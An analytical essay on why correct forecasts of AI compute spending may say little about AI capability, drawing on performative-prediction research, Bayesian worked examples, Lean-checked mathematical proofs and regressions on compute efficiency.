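A forecast can be right about computing growth and wrong about AI capability. The AI Futures Project's compute forecast stayed roughly on pace while the project moved its dates for automated research by years, in both directions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), rates the robustness of compute trends "high" and that of specific dates "low". It notes that compute is necessary for capability but not sufficient. A correct forecast of spending therefore supports a claim about capability only to the extent that the people who spent the money knew something about capability.

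### How much a correct forecast should change a reader's mind

Suppose a reader sees a 50% chance that the growth in AI spending rests on real returns and a 50% chance that it rests on investors' belief that the growth will continue. A researcher then predicts that spending will double within two years, and it does.

In the first hypothetical case, the researcher keeps the forecast private. The forecast has an 80% chance of coming true if growth rests on real returns and a 20% chance if growth rests on belief, since a boom built on belief could collapse at any time. In 100 worlds, 50 of each kind, the forecast would come true in 40 of the worlds with real returns and 10 of the worlds with only belief. Real returns would explain the growth in 40 of those 50 successes, so a correct forecast raises the probability of that explanation from 50% to 80%.

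If the researcher published the forecast and investors acted on it, the forecast's chance of coming true rises to 60% in the worlds where growth depends on investors' belief. It comes true in 30 of those worlds and still in 40 of the worlds with real returns, so a fulfilled forecast raises the probability of real returns only to 40 out of 70, or 57%.

| | Private forecast | Published forecast |
|---|---|---|
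| Chance of success if growth rests on real returns | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of success if growth rests on belief | 20% | 60% |
| Probability of real returns after a success | 80% | 57% |
| Probability of real returns after a failure | 20% | 33% |

In this example, publishing a forecast also makes its failure less informative. It would take five published successes in a row to change a reader's mind as much as one private success would, and only if the successes were independent. They rarely are, because the boom that fulfils one forecast also helps to fulfil the next. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can make them all wrong in the same direction.

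The 60% is an invented figure for feedback that nobody has measured. Publication could also make the forecast more likely to succeed if the returns are real. If it raised that chance to 90%, a success would put the probability of real returns at 60%. A forecast that people resist can be stronger evidence when it comes true. If publication alarmed local officials and cut the chance of success under belief alone to 10%, but left the chance under real returns at its original level, a success would raise the probability of real returns to 89%.

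### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

Machine-learning researchers call the same problem "performative prediction". Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced the term in *Performative Prediction* (2020) for computer models whose predictions change what they predict. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that a customer will default and charges a higher interest rate because of the risk, which makes default more likely.

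A forecast that influences outcomes can be good in two ways. It is stable if no other forecast would have fitted the resulting outcomes better, as with the self-confirming forecast in the simple spending model. It is optimal if it has the lowest average error when each alternative is judged by the outcomes that alternative would have produced.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the published forecast is 50%, and each ten-point increase in the forecast raises the chance of heads by two points. The error is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0.

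| Published chance of heads | Actual chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 0.250 |
| 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83% (optimal) | 77% | 0.183 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

The forecaster who publishes 75% is exactly right about the chance of heads. The one who publishes 83% overstates it by more than six points but scores slightly better, because the higher forecast makes heads more likely, and events closer to certain are easier to predict. Judging these forecasters only by their average error therefore favors the one who exaggerates.

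Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to reduce a forecast's error, learning and steering. A forecaster learns by finding out how the world works, and steers by making the world easier to predict. A low error alone doesn't show which one happened.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that the outcomes that followed a published forecast are enough to check whether it was stable, but checking whether it was optimal requires knowing what would have followed every other forecast. The history of AI compute includes only the forecasts that people published, so we can't look up how much companies would have spent in 2026 if Epoch AI and OpenAI had predicted a slump for the previous three years.

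### Calibrated and useless

Forecasters usually want to be calibrated, meaning that events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Perdomo proved in 2025 that a forecaster can learn to be calibrated however the public reacts, as long as the outcome is bounded and the forecaster gets enough attempts. He also showed that this calibration can be worth little.

In his example, the true chance of an event is one percentage point closer to 50% than the chance the forecaster publishes. A newsletter might, for instance, publish the chance that each of many start-ups will complete its funding round. If it publishes 20% for a start-up, the true chance becomes 21%, and if it publishes 90%, the true chance becomes 89%.

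Suppose the newsletter randomly gives each start-up either a 50% chance of raising money or a very slightly higher one. About half the start-ups raise money, so the newsletter is calibrated. But its forecasts are practically the same for the start-ups that succeed and the ones that fail, so they explain none of the variation between them. Its average squared error is about 0.25, the same as if it had forecast 50% every time.

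If the newsletter gave every start-up a 0% chance of raising money, only 1% of them would raise it, and the newsletter's error would be 0.01. It would get the same score by giving every start-up a 100% chance, because 99% would then raise money. Two newsletters could make opposite predictions and both have nearly perfect records, even if their writers knew nothing about start-ups.

The example shows that neither calibration nor a low error is enough to establish that a forecaster understands the subject. It doesn't show how strongly forecasts affect AI spending, because real investors follow forecasts much less closely than those in the example. Forecasters of AI compute can't even establish calibration with much confidence. In Perdomo's method, reducing the error tenfold takes about 100 times as many forecasts, and someone who has predicted the next year's compute every year since 2017 has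 made only about ten.

### What a proof checker can establish

Investors' reactions can change spending but not whether a mathematical proof is valid. In December 2026 OpenAI published six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in topology. Mathematicians count two spaces as topologically the same if a continuous map with a continuous inverse connects them. The spaces are smoothly the same if the map and its inverse also have no corners or other places where calculus breaks down. The conjecture was that every space topologically the same as the ordinary four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly the same as it, and OpenAI's model constructed a counterexample.

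The company also released a proof in Lean, a formal language for mathematics that lets a computer check whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms and leaves no steps out. The Lean proof shows that at least one such space exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many, but the Lean proof doesn't cover that.

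Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the conjecture, but anyone with a computer can repeat the rest of the check. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* makes this point about an earlier OpenAI result on the equations of fluid flow, where a Lean proof meant that nobody had to take the company's word for the mathematics. UUNET's customers and investors had no comparable way to check its internet traffic figures.

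A checked proof is much stronger evidence of AI progress than a fulfilled forecast. Suppose a reader thinks AI's reputation in mathematics is equally likely to come from real ability or from hype. A checked solution to a famous problem might have a 30% chance of appearing within a few years if the ability is real, and a 0.1% chance if the reputation is hype. One such proof would then raise the probability of real ability from 50% to over 99%. Publishing optimistic forecasts would make newspaper stories about AI mathematicians more likely under either explanation, but it would barely change the 0.1% chance of a checked proof under hype.

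Experts had disagreed widely about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave it an 81% chance of doing so by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of these problems, and the fluid-flow result settled one about 14 years before 2040. Optimistic forecasts may have persuaded OpenAI to try, or helped it raise the money, but they couldn't have supplied the mathematical argument.

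### What else the money bought

A valid proof is good evidence that a model is capable, but much weaker evidence that compute made it so. The models also relied on earlier human work. The mathematician Kim Morrison explains in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) that one of OpenAI's two proofs uses tools Morrison had developed with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. The Lean proof follows the other one. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that 10,000 AI agents, directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, solved the fluid-flow problem after a long programme of research by others. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that two of those earlier researchers, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, were the heroes of the story.

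Ten thousand agents use a lot of compute, and the human work was already available to anyone. But a company that can afford that many agents can also afford to hire mathematicians, train models on mathematics and choose the problems it is most likely to solve. It can also announce its successes without listing its failures. A company that solves three famous problems after trying five has much stronger models than one that solves three after trying 500.

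Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much of the progress came from compute. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They used a regression to divide the differences in score among compute, improvements shared by the whole field, advantages specific to each developer, and an unexplained remainder.

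Compute accounted for 80–90% of performance among the best models but only 32% of the variation across all 809 models, where developers' methods mattered much more. Over time, the field learned to get the same score with 7.5 times less compute, and some developers of smaller models used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. These efficiency differences were far smaller than the growth in compute behind the top model, which increased by a factor of nearly 5,000.

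The 5,000-fold figure looks too high. Mertens and colleagues compare Meta's Llama 2 70B with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on about 2 trillion tokens, which by their formula took about 8 × 10²³ operations. Multiplying that by 5,000 gives 4 × 10²⁷, about eight times the largest training run known to Epoch AI. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than that run, training compute grew at most about 600-fold between the two models.

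Compute would still have a larger effect than the shared improvement in methods. In the regression, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. For a model that starts out scoring 20%, 600 times the compute raises the score to about 69%, while the improvement in methods raises it to about 33%.

The bigger difficulty is that companies pay for compute, data and researchers with the same money. The regression allows for a lasting advantage at each developer and for progress across the whole field, but not for a company using a growing budget to buy better data and hire better researchers while also buying more chips. Some of the contribution of data and researchers will therefore look like an effect of compute.

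Comparing models of different sizes that one company trained by the same methods avoids much of this problem. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* makes this comparison for two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models trained with more compute could complete longer tasks, and a single straight line on a logarithmic scale explained about 91% of the variation after adjusting for the different starting levels of each family and test. Investors' optimism may have determined how many sizes each company could afford to train, but it did not determine the slope of the line. However, the gains level off somewhat for the largest models, two families are a small sample, and most of the task lengths are estimated from other tests.

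Even this comparison doesn't separate the effects of compute and algorithms over time. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also use compute. A spending boom would therefore increase compute and improve algorithms at once, and someone who saw only the final model couldn't tell how much each had contributed.

### Forecasts that become targets

Belief in a forecast can influence measured capability more directly when a company knows which test people will use. Suppose a widely read forecast predicts that the best model will score 90% on an exam by the end of the year. Companies that don't want to look behind schedule can train on similar questions, and the forecast comes true even though their models improve little at anything else. Kehrenberg and colleagues connect this kind of behaviour with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good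 one once people treat it as a target.

Sarma and colleagues report that when researchers removed an answer option from questions in MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, GPT-4 correctly guessed the missing option 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have been trained on the questions. They also report that the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted to a popular ranking had been tuned for conversational style and differed from the version Meta released.

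Mertens and colleagues found signs of similar targeting in mathematics. After allowing for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 186 times as efficient as those at the 10th percentile on a test of difficult maths problems, compared with 41 times on the broader test. They suggest that some developers may have concentrated on mathematics.

A proof checker is much harder to game than a multiple-choice test, because a company that sets out to prove a theorem and succeeds has really proved it. But the company's focus on mathematics limits what the proof shows about other work. A model's ability to construct an exotic sphere is weak evidence that it can run a hospital's accounts, especially if its developer has spent a year on topology.

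### Useful for planning, weak as a theory

A memory-chip maker deciding how much to produce next year needs to know how many chips customers will order. It doesn't much matter whether they order because AI is profitable or because everyone expects growth. A stable forecast is ideal because it already accounts for how people will react to it.

Why a forecast came true matters more when the investment has to last. In the simple spending model, a correct forecast of 200 is consistent with a feedback strength of 0, 0.5 or 0.9. If forecasters lose confidence and publish 100 instead, spending will stay at 200 with no feedback, but drop to 150 at a strength of 0.5 and to 110 at 0.9. The chip maker can reduce production within a few months. A utility can't scale back that quickly after building a power station to last 30 years, so it has a much stronger reason to find out how strong the feedback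 is.

Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AI forecasts as scenarios to prepare for rather than as estimates to trust. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is, and governments could prepare for rapid AI progress in the same way. This approach works well for preparations that are cheap or useful in any case, such as hiring people who can test AI models. It is little help with the power station, because the utility has to weigh the cost of building it against the probability of needing it.

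The report is less convincing when it rates capital investment "high" for robustness as a sign of progress. It defines robustness to include independence, but elsewhere Sarma and colleagues warn that companies' forecasts and their spending reinforce each other and so don't count as independent confirmation. Although the amount of investment is easy to observe, it is a much less robust measure of how close AI is to any particular ability than of investment itself.

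### Detecting and removing the influence of forecasts

The most direct way to detect feedback is to change the forecast deliberately and see whether outcomes change. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for software that makes a steady stream of predictions. The software temporarily replaces its real predictions with an artificial pattern, which it reverses at regular intervals. If cases of some kind become more common whenever the software gives them a particular label, the predictions are probably causing the change.

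The method worked well in simulations of 100,000 cases, but it reported feedback that wasn't there in up to 20% of runs, and changes from other causes could hide the effect. The AI boom can't be repeated that many times, and publishing deliberately wrong forecasts to investors would be dishonest. A research group could run a smaller, honest version by choosing at random which of 200 utilities receive its report first, then comparing the two groups' plans before the rest receive it. That would measure the effect of one report on one kind of reader.

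A forecaster can also remove the feedback by keeping the forecast secret. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that in Grunberg and Modigliani's theory a private prediction, unlike a public one, can't affect events. The forecaster could give the text to a trustee, or publish only a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that lets readers confirm later that the text hasn't changed. Forecasters would also have to register every sealed forecast in advance, because otherwise somebody could seal ten predictions and open only the one that came true.

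Sealing a forecast removes only that forecast's influence. If a sealed prediction of rapid growth comes true because investors read five similar public predictions, it deserves little more credit than the public ones. A forecaster who seals a prediction has to avoid acting on it too, since a hedge fund that trades on a secret forecast can still move prices. Sealing also makes a forecast useless to anyone who needs it to plan, which is a serious drawback if the forecast is a warning.

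Sealing also gives no protection against a forecaster who repeats what companies have announced. To test for this, a judge can compare the forecast with the companies' own plans on the day it was made. Suppose companies plan to spend $750 billion next year, a forecaster predicts $900 billion and they spend $850 billion. The plans were off by $100 billion and the forecast by only $50 billion, so the forecast contained information that the plans didn't. If the forecaster had instead predicted $755 billion and companies had spent $754 billion, the forecast would have been more accurate but added almost nothing to the plans. A judge still can't detect feedback this way, because companies may have raised their plans in response to the $900 billion forecast.

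### Forecasting capability for a given amount of compute

The most useful change would be to forecast capability conditional on compute, by predicting what AI will do in, say, 2030 if the leading company has a given amount of compute by then. When the year arrives, a judge can use the actual amount of compute to check the prediction. Investors' beliefs can affect how much compute the company has, but the forecaster gets no credit for that.

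*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* shows how much a forecast can depend on its assumption about compute growth. If OpenAI's compute kept growing at its 2018–2025 rate, AI would complete tasks that take a person a month, with 50% reliability, in 2029. OpenAI's own projections at the time showed growth slowing after about 2028, which would delay this to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. The paper's website lets users enter other compute paths and see the resulting dates.

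Sarma and colleagues want more conditional forecasts for a different reason. An official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell whether a policy would raise or lower that chance, but could if given forecasts for several levels of investment.

The conversion from compute to capability may still be wrong, because it assumes that compute, rather than the supply of researchers, limits progress in algorithms. METR's 2026 estimate that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research makes this assumption doubtful, since AI researchers could find better algorithms without a matching increase in chips. Companies also disclose so little about their training that someone judging the forecast might not know how much compute to enter.

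A fall in funding would test the model's conversion of compute into AI progress at a level of compute that the optimists weren't predicting. From 2019 to 2025, the length of task that AI could complete doubled about every seven months. The model implies that if growth in compute halved, the doubling time would lengthen to about 14 months. If the doubling time stayed near seven months, compute would matter less than the model assumes, and if progress nearly stopped, compute would matter more.

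The cause of the fall would affect how much anyone could learn from it. If investors withdrew because new models had disappointed them, slower progress would be both a cause and a result of the fall in funding. Researchers might also leave at the same time. Late deliveries like those that made Microsoft cut its spending forecast in October 2026 would make a cleaner test, particularly if one company lost capacity and a similar competitor didn't. Either way, the answer would come slowly, because companies order so far ahead that money withheld at the end of 2026 would mostly affect models trained in 2028.
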